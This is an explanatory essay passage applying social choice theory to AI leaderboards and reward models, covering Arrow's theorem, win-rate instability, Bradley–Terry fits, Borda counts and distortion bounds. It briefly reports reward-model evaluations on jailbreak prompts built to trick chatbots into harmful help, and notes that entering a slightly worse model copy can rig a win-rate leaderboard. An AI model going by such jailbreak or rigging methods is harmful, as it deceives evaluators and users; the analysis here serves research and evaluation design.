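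| Rank | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| **2** | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| **3** | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all of them, even though each criterion ranks the models consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

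Votes also don't reflect the size of the differences. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, although it gets 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 gets 65%. Most buyers would consider those small advantages a bad reason to prefer GPT-3.5.

### Arrow's theorem for leaderboards

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no alternative to majority voting can remove every problem of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the theorem's five conditions, which translate to leaderboards as follows.

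| Condition | What it requires of a leaderboard |
|---|---|
| **Unrestricted domain** | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the criteria. |
| **Social ordering** | The result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. |
| **Weak Pareto** | If every criterion ranks A above B, so does the leaderboard. |
| **Non-dictatorship** | No criterion gets its way on every pair of models that it doesn't tie. |
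| **Independence of irrelevant alternatives** | The order of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders A and B. |

If there are at least three models, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails only social ordering.

The Formal Logic results help explain why the conditions conflict. Suppose a rule meets all of them except perhaps non-dictatorship. It must rank the three models, but it can't follow all three majorities. So for at least one pair, a model favoured by only one criterion must rank at least as high as its rival. Suppose this happens with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where only accuracy favours GPT-4. By independence, GPT-4 then ranks at least as high as GPT-3.5 whenever the criteria split this way, wherever they rank Qwen1.5.

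Now suppose that Qwen1.5 comes directly below GPT-3.5 on every criterion. By weak Pareto, the leaderboard must rank GPT-3.5 above Qwen1.5, so it must also rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5. But GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 only on accuracy, so accuracy has determined the ranking of a second pair even though Qwen1.5 does better on time and length. Similar rearrangements extend this result to every pair.

The combined ranking also follows accuracy when only one of the other criteria disagrees with it. Suppose accuracy and length rank A above B, and time ranks B above A. Add a model D that accuracy ranks between A and B, and that the other two criteria rank first. A must rank above D, because the combined ranking follows accuracy when both other criteria disagree with it, and D must rank above B, because all three criteria agree. A therefore ranks above B. The combined ranking always follows accuracy, which makes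 accuracy a dictator. If the rule had gone against a different majority at the start, the dictator would have been time or length.

The same argument works for two criteria. A rule based only on safety and capability rankings must always follow the same ranking when the two conflict, as must a rule based on scores with separate units and zeros.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most controversial condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie objects that it excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the order of Al Gore and George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. A similar objection applies to leaderboards. If twenty models fall between models A and B on safety, the gap is probably larger than if none do. But that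 number also depends on who chose to enter the leaderboard, which has nothing to do with A or B.

### Which comparisons restore a weighted sum?

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that satisfactory social choices require more information. But knowing the size of the differences on each criterion is not enough, because Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains if the scores are cardinal but can't be compared across voters.

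Independence means that the rule can use only A's and B's scores on each criterion when it compares them. If each criterion has its own arbitrary unit and zero, those two scores show only which model ranks higher on that criterion, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Min-max normalisation and z-scores avoid this only by violating independence.

A common unit makes a weighted sum possible, even if each criterion has its own zero. Because the zeros are arbitrary, a ranking rule can depend only on the differences between two models' scores. If giving up two capability points for one safety point is an improvement from one starting pair of scores, it must be an improvement from every other. The rule therefore has a single trade-off rate, as a weighted sum does. The common unit doesn't determine that rate, so somebody still has to choose it.

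An analyst can also rank models by their minimum score if she can say whether a model's safety is at a higher or lower level than its capability. If every score is positive and has a true zero, she can use a weighted geometric mean without a common unit. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, warns that some reasonable rules are unavailable even if both differences and levels are comparable. The possible rules must still ignore a range of questions about distribution.

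Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about how to choose between theories. In *Theory choice and social choice*, Okasha (2011) treats criteria such as accuracy and simplicity as voters that rank theories, and argues that Sen's escape from Arrow's theorem can work there too. One objection is that these criteria can rank a given set of theories in only a few ways, so a rule for choosing theories doesn't need an unrestricted domain. Okasha replies to his critics in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. The objection has some force for leaderboards, where fast models also tend to be small and cheap, but a rule for future models should allow for combinations nobody has seen yet.

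*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes judging all the criteria on one scale of verdicts. For AI models, the verdicts could be "poor", "adequate" and "good". This needs no numerical unit, but it assumes that "adequate" safety and "adequate" capability are equally good. The people who assign the verdicts would have to justify that assumption.

### Win rates change when new models enter

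Many leaderboards rank models by mean win rate, a voting rule that always produces a ranking. A model's mean win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against every other model on every task or criterion. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) describes HELM as using this rule. It gives the same order as average rank and the Borda count, in which each voter (here, a task or criterion) gives a model one point for every model ranked below it.

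*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains that mean win rate and pairwise majority take the same steps in a different order. Mean win rate first scores each model within every task and then averages over the tasks, whereas pairwise majority first counts how many tasks each model in a pair wins. Adding another model can therefore change a pair's win rates but not its majority.

In an example from Zhang and Hardt, nine tasks rank three models, and then a fourth model, D, joins.

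| Number of tasks | Ranking before D | Ranking after D |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| **3** | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| **2** | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B tie with ten wins each. Adding D brings B to nineteen wins and A to sixteen, although A and B remain in the same order on every task. B gains more because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six. B's developer could therefore move B into first place by entering a slightly worse version of it.

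Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in HELM's data. For each MMLU subject, they took the 15 most accurate models and ordered them by average rank on accuracy, time and length. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one more model changed the order of at least two of the original 15. In High School World History, the added model was Llama 2, the least accurate of the 16. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank on time without lowering GPT-3.5's. Claude fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

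Some voting rules produce more stable rankings than others when models are added. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) started with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard, added more until there were thirty, and counted how often a new system changed the order of the existing ones. Averaged over 50 runs, the order changed about eight times under Borda and about three times under the Copeland rule, which subtracts a model's majority defeats from its majority wins. It never changed under the arithmetic mean, because a model's mean doesn't depend on the other models, but averaging requires scores on a common scale.

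### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt studied how stability relates to the diversity of a benchmark's tasks, which they measured by how much the ranking of models differs from task to task. For win-rate benchmarks, they ranked the top 20% of models alone. They then searched the other 80% for a group whose addition would change that ranking the most.

In tests of eleven win-rate benchmarks, the more diverse ones were generally less stable. Diversity correlated at 0.61 with the share of model pairs that changed order. On over half of the benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking.

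For benchmarks that average scores, adding models doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones, so Zhang and Hardt tested stability by replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their expected order. They chose the amount of noise in each task to change the overall ranking as much as possible. Diversity and instability had a correlation of 0.96 across these benchmarks.

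Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because if every task ranks the models the same way, new models can't reorder the old ones and noise can't change the expected order. The tests also measure the worst case, so they don't show how often rankings change in practice. For averaged scores, adding noise to a task is similar to reducing its weight, and a designer could argue that weights are meant to affect the ranking. Even so, safety and capability tests would probably be a diverse set, so a combined leaderboard is likely to be sensitive to such choices.

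### How common are cycles?

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. They counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle on any three of six measures. That allows roughly 30,000 combinations per subject, so the high count does not mean that cycles are common.

They also tested 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of three to six measures, which gave 198,702 combinations across all the subjects. Pairwise majority produced a transitive ranking in 93.7% of them, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. But four of the six measures in this test were versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match an answer. With only one accuracy measure, plus time and length, pairwise majority produced a transitive ranking 80.8% of the time.

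Cycles are less likely when one model is clearly the best. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models on a financial task, where Claude beat the other three. It also recommends checking whether the metrics can distinguish the models before attributing a disagreement between rankings to the voting rule.

Rankings with certain structures can't produce a cycle. They are single-peaked if one can arrange the models along a line so that each criterion has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. With three models, this means that at least one is never last. In Formal Logic each model is last once, so the condition fails. For a subject called Human Aging, Gordienko and colleagues give these rankings:

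| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
| **Time** | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| **Length** | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

GPT-4-0613 is never last, and it beats each of the others by two votes to one. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked rankings and an odd number of voters, pairwise majority always gives a transitive ranking. The winner is the median voter's favourite. The median voter and everyone whose favourite is further left prefer this model to any model on its right, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies in reverse to models on its left.

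Group-separable rankings also prevent cycles when the number of criteria is odd. Rankings are group-separable if any set of models can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks one whole group above the other, though criteria may disagree about which group is higher. With three models, at least one must never rank in the middle. GPT-4-1106 is such a model in Human Aging, where it always ranks first or last.

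Rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures (41%), and group-separable in all subjects for 1,208 (35%). The first figure falls to 30% if ties are broken at random instead of alphabetically. It also depends heavily on the measures. Rankings were single-peaked in all subjects for 411 of the 415 combinations that used only accuracy measures, but for only 1,015 of the 3,071 that included time or length. Rankings of larger sets of models were also less often single-peaked. With three measures, 93% of the individual rankings were single-peaked for three models and 23% for nine.

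A buyer who needs only one model can do without a full ranking. When models were compared on accuracy, time and length, one model beat every other in 84% of cases. But votes can depend on tiny differences. Gordienko and colleagues took the cases with a transitive ranking and let each running time vary by up to 10%. The winner was certain to stay the same in 86% of these cases, and the whole ranking was certain to stay the same in 67%.

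### What to do with a cycle

The Kemeny–Young rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. If the pairwise majorities form a strict ranking, the rule returns that ranking. Otherwise, it goes against some of the majorities. In the nine-task example, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Kemeny–Young overrides the narrowest majority, C over A, and ranks them A, B, C. Unlike mean win rate, it also keeps A above B after D joins, but by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence in other cases.

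In Formal Logic, all three majorities are 2 to 1, so Kemeny–Young can't choose between them, and three rankings each disagree with four of the nine votes. Borda also ties all three models. Finding the Kemeny–Young ranking can take a huge amount of computation when there are many models, so Rofin and colleagues left it out of their comparison. According to *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), Kemeny–Young has the advantage of handling partial rankings, such as those from tests that covered only some of the models.

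A leaderboard can also publish a partial ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. The simplest version ranks A above B only if A Pareto-dominates B. This meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness, but it leaves undecided every pair on which safety and capability disagree. Treating undecided pairs as ties doesn't help much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Allan Gibbard showed that if ties need not be transitive but the other conditions hold, there must be a group of voters (here, the criteria) whose members each have a veto. If the group has only one member, that member is a dictator. If it includes every criterion, any one of them can stop one model from ranking above another.

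Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlisting method that ranks more pairs of models. If no model beats every other, a buyer shortlists the smallest group in which each member beats every model outside it. She then weighs the criteria according to her own priorities, but only to choose among the shortlisted models.

### Do these results apply to safety criteria?

The measures used as voters in the HELM MMLU study covered accuracy and efficiency, not safety. The study's closest test to safety compared six conventional classifiers, not language models, on PMLB, a collection of 63 datasets. It ranked them by accuracy and by robustness to two kinds of corrupted data. The rankings were single-peaked on only seven datasets and group-separable on eleven, but pairwise majority still gave a complete ranking on 51 and a classifier that beat every other on 60. Robustness is only one part of safety,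 and all three measures concern how reliably a classifier gives correct answers, so they may agree more than a refusal test and a programming test would.

Zhang and Hardt included benchmarks for fairness, robustness and nudity in generated images. In each benchmark, the voters were different tasks measuring the same criterion, so the results concern disagreements between fairness tasks, for example, rather than conflicts between safety and capability.

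Safety criteria could form a single-peaked pattern if models range from very cautious to very permissive. Cautious models would do best on a test of harmful requests and permissive models on a test of harmless ones, while a model in between might do best on a test that penalises both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Pairwise majority would then choose the middle model. This pattern is plausible, but a company would need to check it with its own models, and adding coding ability or cost as criteria could break it.

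Voting also doesn't remove the need for weights, because each criterion's influence depends on how many similar criteria are included. Suppose a leaderboard has three capability tests and two safety tests, and the tests of each kind rank models the same way. A more capable model then always beats a safer one, however small its lead in capability and however unsafe it is. If the designer adds two more safety tests that give the same ranking as the first two, the safer model always wins instead.

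## Do pairwise judgements of AI outputs measure a utility?

Pairwise majority voting uses only which of two outputs more people prefer. Public arenas and reward models also use the size of the majority. The larger the share of people who prefer output A to output B, the further A's score rises above B's. The gaps between scores have definite sizes, so the scores look like cardinal utilities.

The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that A beats B as

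P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Put another way, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

A computer fits the scores by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. It does this by minimising a loss, the sum of log(1 + e^(−(s_winner − s_loser))) over all votes. A vote adds little to the loss if the winner has a much higher score than the loser, and a lot if the loser has the much higher score. At the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An output that never loses would get an infinite score, so analysts often add a penalty for large scores.

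Chatbot Arena uses this method to rank models. Its users submit a prompt, see the responses of two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025, *Distortion of AI Alignment*). Reward models use the same loss for individual responses.

Developers then train a language model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from its original behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, so that A's reward is higher by log 1.5, or 0.41. If the original model produced A and B equally often, the trained model produces A 60% of the time when β is 1, in line with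 the raters, but 98% of the time when β is 10.

### When does a single score fit the votes?

R. Duncan Luce, one of the inventors of additive conjoint measurement, proposed Luce's choice axiom, which says that the ratio of the probability of choosing A to that of choosing B does not depend on which other options are available. If the axiom holds, each option has a positive strength, and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the available options' total strength. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, where an option with score s has strength e^s.

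For votes between pairs, the axiom implies a product rule for every three outputs:

odds(A over B) × odds(B over C) × odds(C over A) = 1.

For a perfect fit, if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, A must beat C by six to one, or 86% of the time.

The product rule is also sufficient for such scores to exist, as long as no output wins every vote against another. An analyst can give one output a score of 0 and every other output the logarithm of its odds against that one. By the product rule, the gap between any two scores then equals the logarithm of the odds between those two outputs. The scores are unique up to adding the same number to all of them, but only if the logistic formula is fixed. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the analyst could instead use strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores. With a different formula, these would predict the votes equally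 well but have different gaps.

Votes between outputs that people can't compare tend to break the rule. Suppose raters have no idea whether a cautious answer is better than a detailed one, and split evenly. They also split evenly between the cautious answer and a slightly improved version of the detailed one, although 95% of them prefer the improved version to the original. The odds are then 19, 1 and 1, which multiply to 19 instead of 1. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational, because she may reverse her choice when the same pair comes up again. Raters who produce reward-model data usually have to choose, so the data don't show whether they found two outputs equally good or couldn't compare them.

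Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the gaps measure how much better one output is than another. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer to the same answer with a typo. The gap is log 99, or 4.6. If only 60% prefer a secure program to a version that leaks its users' passwords, the gap is 0.41. The typo counts eleven times as much because it is easier to see. Treating the gaps as differences in utility assumes that raters make fewer mistakes as the difference in value grows, and that their mistakes decline at the same rate for every kind of difference. That is doubtful for safety, where some of the worst flaws are hard to spot.

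### Scores for raters who disagree

With several raters, the fit can fail even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose a third of the raters rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The odds are 2 for each pair and their product is 8, not 1, so no scores fit. If the raters vote equally often on each pair, every output wins half its votes, and the three fitted scores are equal. The model then predicts a 50% split for every pair, and more votes wouldn't improve the prediction.

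The equal scores also depend on how often raters see each pair. If an arena shows A against B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fitted scores become 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

Majority votes also don't show how much people gain or lose. Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from getting A instead of B, while 40% lose 10. If everyone votes for the output that is better for them, A's score is 0.41 higher than B's, but its mean utility is 3.4 lower. The following table compares this case with three others.

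| Gain from A for 60% | Loss from A for 40% | How raters vote | Votes for A | A's lead in fitted score | A's lead in mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Always for the output better for them | 60% | 0.41 | −3.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | Always for the output better for them | 60% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 10 | By Bradley–Terry on their own utilities | 44% | −0.25 | −3.4 |
| 3 | 10 | By Bradley–Terry on their own utilities | 57% | 0.29 | −2.2 |

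When raters never make mistakes, a loss of 10 and a loss of 0.1 produce the same votes, so no formula could determine from the votes which output has the higher mean utility. Mistakes make the votes more informative because raters with little at stake choose the wrong output more often, which reduces their influence. In the third case, B gets the higher score. But once raters are nearly certain to choose one output, a larger stake hardly changes their votes. Raters who gain 3 from A already choose it 95% of the time, so those who lose 10 can't outweigh them.

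Comparing means also assumes that a gain of 1 for one person equals a gain of 1 for another. Someone who rejects such comparisons between people can't say that A's score is too high or that it measures the group's utility.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's votes but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is voting or which criterion they have in mind. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

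Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to votes with hidden context ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is equivalent to their mean win rate. The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally frequent pairs and a separate score for each output. At the best fit, each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so its actual average win rate, and therefore its Borda count, is also higher.

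If each rater has a fixed ranking, an output's Borda count is the average of its percentile positions in those rankings. An output that a rater ranks last therefore counts the same whether it is disastrous or mildly annoying. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, because a rule that followed the strongest preferences could be dangerous if a few people had extreme ones. But Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by moving a strong rival of their favourite to last place.

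A Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean utility, apart from some unusual distributions, if raters' deviations from the mean are independent and have the same distribution for every output. That condition is plausible when the outputs are summaries of the same article and raters differ only by chance. It is less plausible when one output is a film review and the other a convincing phishing email, because the email is harmless to most people but ruinous to a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from pairwise comparisons alone. The first two rows of the table show why, since they have the same votes but opposite answers.

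For the paper's experiment on safety and helpfulness, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on two halves of a dataset, separately and together. People had judged which of two responses was more helpful and honest in one half, and which was more harmless in the other. The reward models then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the harmful response gets the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which the reward model matches people's judgement of which response is more helpful.

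| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness data only** | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| **Harmlessness data only** | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| **Both, single score** | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| **Both, distribution of scores** | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| **Both, low end of the distribution** | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The single score is a compromise that nobody chose explicitly. When half the votes are on each criterion, the reward model scores the harmful response higher for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. The mix of comparisons acts as a weight on safety, as it did in the training method that looks up safety rules.

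The last two rows come from the paper's proposed remedy, which estimates a distribution of scores for each response. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution, because raters with different criteria disagree about it. Compared with the single-score model, ranking responses by a score near the bottom of this distribution roughly halves the jailbreak rate and lowers helpfulness accuracy by two points. The experiment tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them, so the effect on an actual assistant could be larger or smaller.

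Reward models share another weakness of the Borda count. Adding a slightly worse copy of a leaderboard entry can move the original into first place, and language models often produce near-copies by rephrasing an answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones. This keeps the scores stable when near-copies are added, but someone must first decide how to measure the similarity of two responses.

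According to Halpern and colleagues, when several raters vote on a pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice and treat the other votes as noise. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. A 51 to 49 split then has the same influence as a 99 to 1 split.

### Rewards that overrule everyone

In the Borda result, each response has its own score, whereas a real reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit can rank response B above response A even if every rater prefers A. The fit can also depart from the majority preferences even when they form a consistent ranking that some weighted sum would reproduce. Both failures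 can also occur with a broad class of other loss functions.

These failures happen because all the comparisons share one set of weights. A vote on one pair changes the weights, which changes the scores of every other response. If many comparisons push the weights in one direction, the weights with the lowest total loss may get a few unanimous pairs wrong.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example of how restrictive a weighted sum can be. Three responses have a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, but can't put the middle one first. If the feature were how much a response helps with a risky request, a linear reward could rank refusal or full help first, but never partial help, even if every rater thought partial help was best.

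More flexible rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. Nasipuri and colleagues report later work that extends the failures to polynomials of limited degree. They also note an error in Ge and colleagues' proof, which they say can be corrected without changing the result. Ge and colleagues offer a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a weighted sum can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the best Copeland score. This rule respects unanimity and consistent majorities, provided a weighted sum can reproduce each rater's ranking.

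The theorem by Ge and colleagues proves that failures exist but doesn't show that they are common. The best evidence on real votes is indirect. On a dataset that identifies individual raters, the linear reward that Nasipuri and colleagues propose contradicts unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit does, so the Bradley–Terry fit must contradict some of them. In many reward models, training also changes the features, and the linear results don't directly cover that case.

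### How much utility can a vote-fitted score lose?

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable mean utility to the mean utility of what a method selects. In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user votes according to a Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness β, which describes the voters, not the strength of training. At β = 5, a user with utility 1 for one output and 0 for another picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

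Suppose a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the rest get 0.1 from B and 0 from A. At β = 5, the votes split almost exactly in half, even though A's mean utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. Someone who therefore picks at random could end up with B and lose 60% of the achievable utility. The votes lose information because the formula flattens out for large differences in utility, which gives the users who care most too little influence.

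Gölz and colleagues generalise this example. If each user votes once and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The distortion of a Bradley–Terry fit is at most D², or about 6.4. For large β it is at least roughly β, twice the best that any method can guarantee. These bounds cover an unrestricted choice between outputs, with both members of each pair drawn independently.

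The guarantee gets much worse when training has to keep a model close to its original behaviour, because the distortion of reward-based training can then grow exponentially with β. A reward model may be accurate about outputs that appear in most comparisons but inaccurate about two that are rarely compared. If the original model almost always produces one of those two, training chooses between them using inaccurate rewards. If the choice of pairs is also correlated, as in an arena that favours matches between leading models, the distortion has no upper limit.

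These are all worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. The worst cases still matter to a developer who wants to defend a score without knowing how her users' preferences vary.

### Learning from preferences without a score

If the majorities form a cycle, any set of scores must contradict at least one of them or declare ties. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by training directly on the vote shares. It is based on a game in which two players each choose a language model, and the player whose model gives the preferred response wins. The goal is to find a model that wins at least half the time against every possible opponent. In practice, a developer gets close to such a model by training one against versions of itself.

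For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the solution is a maximal lottery, which picks a response at random, with the chances set so that no single response or other lottery beats it on average. In the example with three equal groups, it picks A, B and C with a chance of one third each. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, D, even when training must stay close to the original model, and regardless of which pairs the raters saw. This is a strong argument for using it over reward-based training. But Nash learning can't account for how strongly people prefer a response if their votes don't record it. If 60% of people gain 1 from A and 40% lose 10, A wins a majority, so an unrestricted maximal lottery always picks A. Nash learning also gives developers only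 a response's chance of beating another, not a measure of how good it is.

Collecting more information from each rater would help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population, whereas one is not. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they prefer one output. A developer could instead ask raters for numerical utilities and fit them by least squares, which Siththaranjan and colleagues show would recover the mean utility. However, this again assumes that different people's numbers are comparable.

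### Do scalar rewards work well enough?

A developer might accept all of this and still use a scalar reward, meaning a single number for each response. Halpern and colleagues say that such methods have been successful on tasks where raters largely agree. Disagreement on those tasks may be mostly noise, and the theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives a reason to expect a scalar reward to rank responses correctly. Their experiment also gives some support for using one. Combining the two kinds of votes reduced the jailbreak rate from 52.4% for the helpfulness-only model to 25.1%, and reduced helpfulness accuracy by only 4.4 points.

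The Borda count also has merits as a voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, it favours responses that are broadly acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. This may be what the developer of a general-purpose assistant wants, although critics object that it rewards blandness. And since a reward model is only a tool for training the assistant, it may not matter whether the reward was anyone's utility if the assistant behaves well.

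This defence is fairly good for tasks such as summarising an article, but weaker for safety. People often judge the trained assistant by asking more raters which responses they prefer. If the original votes undercounted a large loss to a minority, the new ones will probably undercount it too. The jailbreak experiment avoided this problem by checking the scores against responses already identified as harmful. A developer relying on the success of scalar rewards needs that kind of independent evidence.

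### The reward hypothesis

A more ambitious defence is that a scalar reward can express any goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated this as the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

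Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make the reward hypothesis precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the preference meets their first four conditions, which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, each history has a utility. One could then define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility. But this reward might depend on everything that happened before, so an agent might need a complete memory to calculate it.

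The fifth condition makes it possible to calculate the reward from the latest step alone. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiply the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends on t but not on the histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

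u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h.

Suppose a company considers an assistant's second leak of private data 100 times as bad as its first. Take two histories that differ only in whether a leak occurs. Adding an earlier leak to the start of both multiplies the difference in their value by 100. If the two histories instead differ only in how many tasks the assistant completes, adding the earlier leak leaves the difference unchanged. No single γ fits both cases, so a reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express this preference. The company can fix this by including the number of earlier leaks in what it observes at each step, so that a second leak is a different kind of step from a first and has its own reward.

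*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks have no such reward. In one example, an agent moves between two states and can take action 1 or 2 in each. The designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. Taking the same action in both states is then optimal too, although the designer doesn't accept it. Bowling and colleagues explain that this task violates their fifth condition.

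The dispute over scalar rewards sharpened in 2021, when David Silver and colleagues published "Reward is enough". As Bowling and colleagues quote it, the paper claims that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". This claim is about where intelligence comes from, while Sutton's is about what goals a reward can express. A published reply is titled "Scalar reward is not enough", and the disagreement is mainly about goals with several objectives.

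Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept that a reward with several components can express more goals than a scalar one, but point out that each of the extra goals violates at least one of the five conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the same result as a limitation, because a scalar reward cannot express goals that allow incomparable or incommensurable values. A safety officer who has no view on how much capability a point of safety is worth violates completeness, and a goal that caps expected harm can violate independence and continuity.

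The theorem therefore supports a scalar reward only for someone who accepts its conditions, and the critics can reasonably reject some of them. It also doesn't support one for a group whose majority preferences form a cycle, even if each member's own preferences meet all five conditions.

### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

Researchers also use pairwise choices to study the preferences of language models themselves. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answers "A" would appear indifferent.

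They then fitted a model that treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chance of preferring x to y is

P = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

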